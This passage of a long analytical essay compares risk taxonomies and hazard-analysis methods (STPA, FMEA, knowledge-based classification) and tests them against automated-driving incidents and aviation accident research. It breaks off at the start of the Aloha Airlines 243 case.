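Researchers who study AI more broadly have built taxonomies that group risks by cause and type. The best known are in MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database of over 1,600 risk descriptions taken from published sources. One classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The other sorts the same risks into seven subject areas, such as misinformation, misuse, and the safety failures and limitations of AI systems.

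In a related project, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks and sorted them into four categories: governance, technical measures, operations and transparency. They also tried sorting by the risk each mitigation addressed and by who carried it out, but a combination of life-cycle stage and type of target fit the most mitigations. The final version had 23 subcategories and covered all but 16 mitigations.

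Such a taxonomy helps organisations check whether they mean the same thing by a term. Saeri and colleagues found that people used "red teaming", which usually means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, to refer to different activities. A safety manager can also use the taxonomy to spot a neglected area, such as protection for people who report problems at a company that tests its models thoroughly. It helps less with choosing a remedy for a given risk. Only seven of the 13 frameworks explicitly linked their mitigations to risks, and four did not link them at all.

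### Unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI and argues that splitting a system into components can hide how they affect one another.

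*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out the four steps. The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the system itself, such as a taxi too close to the car ahead, and not an outside condition such as ice. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands going one way and the feedback coming back. In the third step they take each command and look for four ways it could be unsafe:

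- The controller does not give the command when it is needed.
- The controller gives the command when it is dangerous.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or continues too long.

Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command. For example, the controller's model of the road may be wrong, or feedback may arrive late. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, shows how to turn each of the four forms into a requirement. If braking is dangerous in a certain situation, the requirement is that the controller must not brake in that situation.

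This method can reveal hazards without anyone first asking what is unknown. Analysts need the list of commands and the four prompts, but they do not have to guess which object will confuse the camera. The method also covers systems that work as specified but are still unsafe. In a preliminary comparison for ships controlled from shore, *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) cites work that applies STPA to shortcomings of the intended function, but none that applies FMEA to them.

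The work required can be modest. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That estimate depends on hindsight, since the incidents had already happened.

### Which method finds more hazards

Sulaman and colleagues compared the two methods on the same braking system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. The FMEA identified 21 hazards and the STPA identified 22, for a combined total of 30 distinct hazards. According to the paper's matching table, eight appeared only in the FMEA and 11 only in the STPA. The text gives nine instead of 11, apparently because two STPA hazards that each match two FMEA entries were counted twice.

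Three of the hazards that only STPA found were forms of unnecessary automatic braking, although the article gives false brake activation as an example of a failure that an FMEA could include. Two analysts with very different experience each carried out one of the analyses, so the difference in results may be due more to the analysts than to the methods. Neither analysis found any hazard from human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system.

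The eight hazards that only FMEA found include a slow operating system and the attacker posing as a measuring device. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) reports that engineers often think STPA covers all the causes that older methods find, and more. On this evidence, a company that dropped FMEA for that reason could miss some hazards. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other.

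In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements but took these beginners longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. Producing more requirements does not necessarily mean finding more hazards, and the count gives trivial and vital requirements the same weight.

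The most favourable evidence comes from aviation. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and three other bodies learned STPA and tried it on real systems. They found flaws that independent teams using the standard methods had missed. The report also describes a 2014 analysis of an aircraft engine control system at Rolls-Royce. The system had passed the standard assessments and flown for two years, but STPA identified 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes. Aircraft with similar systems that had been approved without STPA later had two double engine shutdowns. Both happened in the way the analysis had predicted.

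A prediction made years before the event is much better evidence than a survey of people who have just taken a course. But the test put the standard methods at a disadvantage, because the specialists worked on systems in which those methods had already missed flaws. A new FMEA team might also have found something. Thomas co-wrote the handbook on STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors, so both had reason to hope for a good result. Teikari's independent 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT offers similar but less dramatic evidence. It found that in some systems STPA had exposed faults that traditional methods ignored.

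### The reply from defenders of sorting by knowledge

Defenders of the four-way classification can answer that all these schemes rate only hazards that someone has listed. An engineer cannot give an integrity level to a malfunction that nobody has thought of, and FMEA requires the analyst to name a part and a way it can fail. Gleirscher notes that a risk model often labels some machine states as safe and others as dangerous, and leaves the rest unlabelled. An auditor working from a checklist cannot tell these unlabelled states from harmless ones.

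Taxonomies have the same limitation. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) compared MIT's mitigation taxonomy with 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. They had to add four categories and nine subcategories, which account for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels they assigned, or 40%. That figure probably overstates how much the taxonomy was missing. Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as something that reduces risk, but one of the new categories is "Avoidance & Denial", and denying a problem does not reduce risk. Popchanovska and colleagues also prompted a language model to extract the actions from the articles, a task that Saeri and colleagues found language models could not do reliably.

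STPA is harder to dismiss because it generates its own list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas (2018) claim in the *STPA Handbook* that engineers can use it to identify early the "unknown unknowns" that were once found only in operation. The example of the port city's taxis suggests that this is partly right. An analyst would ask when steering along a lane marking is dangerous, and would soon reach the case in which the marking is not real, without needing to think of the glass tower. The hazard would be on the list, but the stripe of sunlight that triggers it and the stripe's frequency would still be unknown.

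The gulls on the quay, which other drivers swerve to avoid, are a harder case. An analyst would find that hazard only if the control diagram included both birds and other drivers, and somebody has to decide what to include. That person may leave out something relevant, so the diagram is subject to the same ontological uncertainty as any other model.

### One plastic bag

Suppose a plastic bag blows across the lane in front of an automated car on a motorway. The car mistakes the bag for a solid object and brakes hard with a van close behind. The grades and scores in the table are illustrative, and the aviation row treats the car as if aircraft rules applied to it.

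| Scheme | Question | Answer for the bag | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive integrity level | How severe is the harm, how common is the situation, and can people avoid it? | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, or level C, but only if a malfunction causes the braking | Makes faults that trigger braking rare, and deals with the bag under ISO 21448 |
| Aviation classes | What is the worst likely effect? | Hazardous: the crash could kill a few people | Aims for less than one such event in 10 million hours and develops the software to level B |
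| FMEA | Which part could fail, and how? | The detector reports a solid obstacle: 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 out of 125 | Improves the detector or adds a radar check |
| EU AI Act | What is the system for? | Keeping a vehicle safe: potentially high-risk, but mostly left to vehicle law | Follows the vehicle approval rules |
| MIT's taxonomies | Who or what caused the harm, was it intended, and when did it arise? | An AI system, unintentionally, after deployment | Looks under testing, safety engineering and monitoring for remedies |
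| STPA | When is a command unsafe? | "Brake hard" is unsafe when nothing solid is ahead and a vehicle is close behind | Makes the braking decision take account of the vehicle behind |
| Four-way classification | Are we aware of the hazard, and do we understand it? | Known unknown: the team knows that bags can cause braking, but not which bags or how often | Runs trials with bags and counts needless braking on the road |

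The integrity level is the easiest answer to misread. An engineer who assigns level C and stops there has protected the van against a sensor failure, but no sensor has failed here. Similarly, an analyst who looks only for broken parts may never reach the FMEA row. STPA comes closest to a design change, because the distance to the van matters regardless of what the camera has seen.

STPA also produces the opposite requirement, because failing to brake hard is unsafe when the object is solid, and a child's bicycle under a plastic sheet may look much like a bag. But STPA does not establish how certain the car should be before it brakes. To decide that, the team needs to know how often the detector makes each mistake, which requires the trials in the last row.

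A brake that reacts to anything solid will also react to some things that only look solid, such as the bag. Sorting by knowledge gives a good reason to fit such a brake, but an engineer who sorts by consequence is more likely to ask about the van.

### One axis for harm and another for knowledge

Engineers can use the schemes together because each covers a different aspect of risk. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) formally combines two of them by assigning hazards, losses and measures of risk to each pairing of a driving context with an unsafe command from STPA. The risk rating then ranks the entries identified through STPA. A team can also use Aven's strength-of-knowledge rating to record how well it understands each entry. The examples below come from the taxi company.

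| | Well understood | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Could kill** | A tram cannot stop in time: build and test the rule to the strictest level. | A pedestrian steps out in river fog: suspend the service first, then run the trials. |
| **Minor harm at worst** | A door sensor fails at a steady rate: replace it on schedule. | Doors sometimes reopen in heavy rain: record each case and look for a pattern. |

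The plastic bag belongs in the upper right, at least until the trials are complete. Meanwhile, the company could limit how hard the car brakes when the radar does not confirm the object and a vehicle is close behind. The limit would have to be cautious because of the bicycle under the sheet.

Combining the schemes might also save money. One specialist in Thomas and Van Houdt's project suggested building most of an aircraft system to level C, adding monitors built to level A, and having several kinds of specialist examine the whole system with STPA. Engineers would put less formal effort into each part but better understand how the parts work together, and the result might be safer than building every critical component to level A.

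The two axes are not fully independent, because a severity rating depends on what the team knows about the hazard and can be wrong. Thomas and Van Houdt cite a helicopter study in which STPA revealed hazards that the standard assessment had wrongly rated as low in severity. A careful team would therefore treat an entry marked "minor harm, poorly understood" as serious until someone has checked the rating.

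## Whose knowledge counts: the record from automated driving

A severity rating reflects what one team knows, but other people and machines may have more information about the same hazard. A driverless car's sensors may detect something its designers never saw, and a bus driver or a remote operator may have information that neither the car nor its designers have. Madala and Do deal with part of this problem by applying the four-way classification separately to the engineers and analysts, to the vehicle as a whole, and to each machine-learning model inside it.

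### One pedestrian, three agents

In their notation, an agent's knowledge *K* combines *D*, what it grasps directly, with *I*, what it infers. They define *I* formally as:

*I* = { *f*(*x*) | *x* ∈ *P*(*D*) and *g*(*f*(*x*)) ∈ *V* }

*P*(*D*) contains every combination of items in *D*. The function *f* maps a combination to a conclusion, and *g* maps that conclusion to one of the two members of *V*, valid or invalid. Each agent has its own *K*, so the same pedestrian can be known to the engineers but unknown to the car.

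The running example is a car with cameras and a lidar in a crowded city. If a camera model detects a pedestrian in one frame and misses her in the next, she is an unknown known for the model, but the cause of the miss is an unknown unknown for the engineers until they examine the frames. If the lidar detects her but the software prioritizes the cameras, the car ignores a correct reading, and she is an unknown known for the car. A pedestrian in a reflective costume is an unknown unknown for engineers who have never seen one.

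This approach helps engineers decide what to add to a car. For instance, a model trained only on traffic signs will never detect a pedestrian, which is harmless as long as another model does.

Some of the labels are strained. Madala and Do classify hazards that engineers deliberately leave out to keep a project simple as unknown knowns. But engineers must identify a hazard before they can decide to leave it out, so it is known by the paper's own definitions. Madala and Do also argue that any road condition the engineers have never heard of must be unknown to the car, but then point out that machine-learning models can handle inputs that were absent from their training. For example, a detector trained on thousands of pedestrians might well detect one in a reflective costume.

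Madala and Do also suggest that the car's unknowns would match the engineers' if its algorithms were robust and not random. Their lidar example seems to contradict this, because a fixed rule that ranks cameras above lidar can suppress a correct detection every time.

The word "know" also has a different meaning for a model that detects pedestrians. Here, "unknown known" means that the model gives inconsistent answers, and "unknown unknown" means its training data had a gap. The distinction is still useful because new training images can fill a gap, while tracking across frames or a second sensor can compensate for inconsistency.

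### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
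|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: emergency |

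Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could predict that such a person would cross only if it tracked them continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

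Once the software detected an emergency, it waited a second before braking, because Uber had added a delay to deal with false alarms. It then planned only a gentle slowdown, because the designers had ruled out full braking when it could only soften a crash, not prevent it. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her. The radar had first detected her from about 350 feet away. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed roughly 135 feet to stop.

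Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes crossed between junctions. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and its training prepared them for it. The NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the software's limits. For the company, the pedestrian was therefore a known hazard that the software was poorly equipped to handle. Uber's engineers may not have worked out how repeated changes in classification would affect the pedestrian's predicted path, and that interaction is a better candidate for an unknown unknown.

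Uber relied on a human operator to cover the gap, but she was looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

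Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). The company made this claim when it already knew the details of the crash. If Uber is right, preventing the crash required better software but no new discovery about pedestrians.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. She survived with serious injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

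Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, its software had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide with each other. One of the taxi's cameras recorded that collision. The software then lost track of the pedestrian and detected her only intermittently. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when immediate braking would still have avoided hitting her, but the software sent its braking command about half a second later. In Madala and Do's terms, the danger was an unknown known for the vehicle, because the software had predicted both paths but did not infer the danger from them.

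The same thing happened after the impact. The software classified the collision as a side impact, and a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi set off again to reach its minimal risk condition at the roadside. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped early only because a wheel slipped as her body resisted the motion, which triggered a separate check on the car's movement. Without that check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

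Contractors in Arizona, who provided remote assistance to the taxis, connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. They saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps. According to Koopman, they seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself early the next morning. For those hours, the dragging was an unknown known within Cruise.

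Cruise then failed to tell regulators about it. The company said this was part of the reason California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* reports that in November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. When Cruise filed that report, it had information that the regulator lacked.

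According to FOX Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. The disagreement is mainly about the first impact. On the dragging, Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

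Cruise had probably thought about run-overs in general, since FOX Business lists misjudging the point of impact among the errors that led the taxi to drive on instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the dragging is a clear example of a functional insufficiency.

The Cruise crash gave other robotaxi companies reason to check for people on the ground before letting a car move off. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which the robotaxi company Zoox submitted to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an accident in San Francisco nineteen months later, on 8 May 2025. An e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox taxi and fell right next to it, and the taxi then started to move.

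### School buses, 2025 and 2026

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA began investigating Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, in October 2025. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) says the agency acted on a media report about a single car that had driven round a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo, quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach.

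Cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly did something similar. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said the defect affected cars that were already "stopped or stopping" for a bus and then drove on too early. In those cases, the software had detected a reason to stop but did not recognize that the reason still applied.

Press accounts differ on the sequence of events. FreightWaves dates the recall to October and the Austin school district's complaint letter to December, but Waymo submitted the recall on 10 December and the district's letter is dated 20 November. According to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025), the district reported five incidents that November after Waymo had told it about software updates. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, forwarded the district's count of 19 incidents to Waymo and asked whether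 the company planned a recall.

Waymo said it had completed its updates by 17 November. On 1 December, another of its cars passed a bus in Austin that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. That brought the total to 20, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to suspend service at times when children get on and off buses, and Waymo had refused.

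According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Whether the signals were active was a known unknown for the car, and stopping to ask was the right response. The agent's wrong answer turned that known unknown into a false belief.

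Five human drivers passed the same bus. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of such violations in the school year and that officials blamed the vast majority on human drivers. That is a fair point in Waymo's favour, but Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A proper comparison would need to count how often each group met a stopped bus.

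The violations continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one on 25 March 2026. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. It did so because most of the incidents had occurred after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The later changes may have worked, although schools were on summer holiday for part of that time.

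Nobody at Waymo could have regarded school buses as an unknown hazard by late 2025. The company did not know whether its fix worked, but that was a known unknown it could have tested with a bus on a closed road.

### Floods, roadworks and smoke, 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The car's perception worked, but the software's response was wrong.

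Waymo imposed "additional" restrictions the same day on when and where its cars could drive, which implies that it already had some. The restrictions kept the cars away from places likely to flood but did not change how the cars reacted to water. Waymo later recalled 3,791 driving systems, and when it filed the recall on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted motorway driving until it had put new measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

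The Phoenix closures were planned, so the road authority knew where they were. They were an unknown known of the simplest kind, and one of Waymo's remedies was to do more to identify planned closures in advance. The May events are harder to classify. Waymo had just dealt with missed closure signs when its cars drove between cones, so roadworks were a known hazard, but this way of entering them may not have been.

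On 20 June, an empty Zoox taxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then reversed out under remote guidance. Firefighters put out cones only afterwards. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox stated that its software might not detect heavy smoke and that the company had never had another event of this kind. But Zoox also described its new software as enhancing an "existing capability" to detect smoke. The company had therefore considered smoke but had not known that this capability could fail.

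### Unknown to whom

The table gives one reading of the six cases. The middle column covers the general hazard, such as a person crossing between junctions, rather than the exact circumstances.

| Case | Did the software register the danger? | Did the company know of the hazard? | Was the hazard new to everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Partly: an object, but never a pedestrian | Yes, it trained operators for it | No |
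| San Francisco | Partly: the first collision and, briefly, her legs | Probably, in general terms | No |
| School buses | Usually: many cars stopped or slowed first | Yes | No |
| Flood | Yes | Yes, it already had some restrictions | No |
| Roadworks | Not reliably | Yes, certainly after April | No |
| Smoke | Not reliably | Yes, it already had smoke detection | No |

Someone already knew about each of the six hazards, and the company involved knew about at least five. The hazards were at most unknown to the software, and the flood was not unknown even in that sense. The companies usually lacked knowledge of their own cars. Waymo knew about school buses but not that its cars would set off again too soon, and Uber knew about pedestrians but perhaps not what would happen when the software changed its classification of one. This supports Madala and Do's main argument that engineers should examine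 the car's unknowns separately from their own, because a list of road dangers would have included all six hazards without revealing any of these weaknesses.

The six-out-of-six result can't be used to estimate how often accidents have known causes, because a company can file a recall only for a defect it can describe, which leaves out hazards that nobody can identify. Broad descriptions also make hazards look familiar. Zoox knew about smoke, but it may not have known about smoke thick enough to hide a fire scene that had no cones.

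Some crashes involve no missing knowledge of this sort. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had come out from behind a parked car and suffered minor injuries, and the Waymo had slowed considerably before impact, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), a report on an Albanian news site. Drivers know that children sometimes come out from behind parked cars, but they can't know when it will happen next.

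### The dispute over "edge cases"

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) sent developers of driverless cars a letter about how the cars behave around police officers, firefighters and ambulances. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a clear pattern over several months of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called the cars' inability to handle these situations a "functional insufficiency" and added: "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

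Morrison told developers to focus their resources on the problem and to expect meetings by the end of the month to present their solutions. He also warned that NHTSA would continue to use its enforcement powers. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's briefing, that the letter names no company and sets no performance standard. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* identifies Waymo as the obvious target and notes that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the issue, although it often does so for similar concerns. Waymo declined to comment.

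The ISO 21448 term "functional insufficiency" does not indicate how often a shortcoming matters. A car that cannot recognise a flare has a functional insufficiency whether it encounters a flare every day or once in ten years. Morrison's letter therefore makes two separate claims, that the cars lack an ability they need and that the situations requiring it are common.

"Edge case" also combines two ideas, that a situation is unusual and that nobody foresaw it. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* explains the industry's term as a situation so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for it. But a situation can be unusual and still easy to foresee. The article's example is the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco, which had a predictable date even though the exact position of each firework was unpredictable. Waymo cars blocked junctions, and at least two drove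 over exploding fireworks.

How rare an event is also depends on whose experience counts. If a car meets an active fire scene once in ten years, its driver could reasonably call that rare. A fleet of 4,000 such cars would meet 400 a year, more than one a day, so these scenes could be routine for the company that runs it. Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars, five times as many as before its recent expansion.

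The same arithmetic supports the industry's best reply. A fleet that grows fivefold will have about five times as many strange encounters even if no car gets worse, so a run of alarming news stories is weak evidence that the cars are becoming more dangerous. A larger fleet also reveals rare problems sooner, and the company can then correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Waymo's restrictions on the day of the flood are an example, but the school bus and roadworks cases show that a correction can reach every car quickly and still fail.

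The industry can also point to its crash record. According to Streetsblog, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) gives the institute's figure as roughly 65%. Waymo itself claims a 94% reduction in crashes with serious injuries. The institute's finding deserves more weight because it is independent, and even a 65% reduction is a large improvement.

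A count of crashes does not answer Morrison's letter, though, because it leaves out delays. A driverless taxi that blocks an ambulance for five minutes may cause a death without hitting anything. Streetsblog makes this point about both emergency crews and school buses. But the letter also omits two important figures, how many emergency scenes the cars passed without trouble and how often human drivers get in the way.

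The evidence favours NHTSA on whether the problem was foreseeable. San Francisco's fire chief had documented 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews in 2023, according to FreightWaves, including cars that ran over hoses or froze at a scene for up to 30 minutes. She reported them to the state commission that was deciding whether to let the companies expand. An emergency scene could therefore hardly be an unknown to a company or a regulator by 2026, even if it could still be one to a particular car.

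Zoox's claim that its smoke incident was the only one of its kind is compatible with Morrison's pattern, because a company with 105 taxis may see one such event while the regulator, which receives reports from every company, sees many. Zoox's safety committee had decided on its recall the day before the letter went out, and NHTSA received the first version of the filing the day it did.

### What followed the letter

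NHTSA's next steps combined encouragement with pressure. The agency said in its announcement of the letter, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had begun work on performance standards for automated driving and on its first major safety guidance since 2017. On 30 July, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years and opened a public consultation on the guidance, which is to cover emergency crews, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash. The agency aims to complete the standards before President Trump's term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

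The formal inquiry NHTSA opened into Waymo in November concerned school buses, not emergency scenes. Albeu also reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways that month because its cars had entered closed sections. A single foreign news site is weak evidence for such a major decision, so the claim needs confirmation from the department.

Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would go further than the letter. As Fischer summarises it, companies would have to run a 24-hour emergency hotline and respond within 30 seconds. Officials could order driverless cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum performance standards, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

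The power to close an area is a direct remedy for an unknown known because it would pass what a fire crew knows to every car in the fleet. Someone would still have to find time to send the notice, though, and the firefighters whose scene the Zoox taxi entered in June had not yet put out their cones.

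## Whether accidents could have been foreseen: the record from aviation

Aviation offers a better test than the road cases of whether some hazards are unknown to everyone, because official investigators spend months or years on one accident and publish what the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline each knew beforehand. Researchers disagree about what these investigations show. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues that some accidents happen even when everyone involved does their job well, because nobody could have foreseen them. The sociologist Barry Turner and the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell argue that most accidents described this way were preceded by warnings that nobody put together, which would make them unknown knowns.

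### Downer: a test can share the error it is meant to find

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, defines an "epistemic accident" as one caused by a technological assumption that turns out to be wrong, although engineers had good reasons to hold it. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, argues that safety tests can miss such errors because a test is informative only if it resembles the real world in every way that matters. There is no limit to the number of things that might matter, but engineers can control only a few, so they have to judge which to include. That judgement is itself a theory about the world, and checking it takes another test, which depends on further judgements. A flawed design can therefore pass a test because the same mistaken belief shaped both.

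Aircraft engine tests illustrate the problem. Engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running engine, using freshly killed ones because thawed birds have lost moisture. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes long-running disputes about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults coincide in a way that nobody could predict. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a blocked filter, closed valves and a hidden warning light combined to cause a partial meltdown. That combination will probably never happen again, and engineers learned nothing new about valves from it. An epistemic accident, by contrast, will probably recur until somebody finds the false belief behind it. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke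 up within four months in 1954, and investigators learned only after the second that stress at the corners of the windows was cracking the fuselage. Epistemic accidents are also more likely in innovative designs, because engineers have less experience with which to correct their theories.

### Turner and Paté-Cornell: the warnings were there

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner studied inquiries into past disasters and found that facts at odds with the official view of a hazard had usually accumulated for years, a stage he called the incubation period. People missed these facts because they trusted established beliefs, dismissed complaints from outsiders or each held only part of the information. In one of his cases, a train hit a slow road transporter on an automatic level crossing at Hixon, England, in 1968, killing 11 people. The haulage company had already complained to the railway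 after a near miss at a similar crossing. Turner therefore called disasters "failures of foresight", although Downer notes that he thought many of them hard to prevent in practice.

In a 2012 article, Paté-Cornell objects to the use of "black swan" and "perfect storm" as excuses. A black swan is an event that nobody could have imagined, and a perfect storm is a rare coincidence of familiar events. She accepts that there are real black swans, such as the arrival of AIDS, but most events called black swans had precursors or near misses. Analysts can estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened by combining what they know about its parts, and revise the estimate when a new signal arrives.

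A hypothetical example shows why it matters to combine warnings. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that a new component has a serious flaw, and a warning sign appears in 80% of flawed components and 10% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, one warning raises the chance of a flaw to about 7.5%, and a second, independent warning raises it to about 39%. If each warning reaches a different department, each has only a modest concern, but anyone who saw both would probably stop the work.

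Downer replies that complex machines constantly produce oddities, nearly all harmless, so a warning may stand out only after the accident. If 60% of sound components in the example also produce the warning, two warnings raise the chance of a flaw from 1% to only 1.8%. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often the same warning appeared and no accident followed, a figure that accident reports rarely include.

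Whether a hazard counts as known also depends on the date. Downer suggests that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster was at least partly an epistemic accident, because the plant's flood defences reflected the best seismology available when engineers designed them. Paté-Cornell points to historical records of very large tsunamis on that coast in 869 and 1611. Downer concedes in a footnote that by 2011 the defences arguably no longer reflected the best seismology. The same hazard could therefore be an unknown unknown to the designers and an unknown known to the people running the plant forty years later.

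### Aloha Airlines 243, 1988

On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant fell to her death and 65 other people were injured, but the pilots landed the aircraft.

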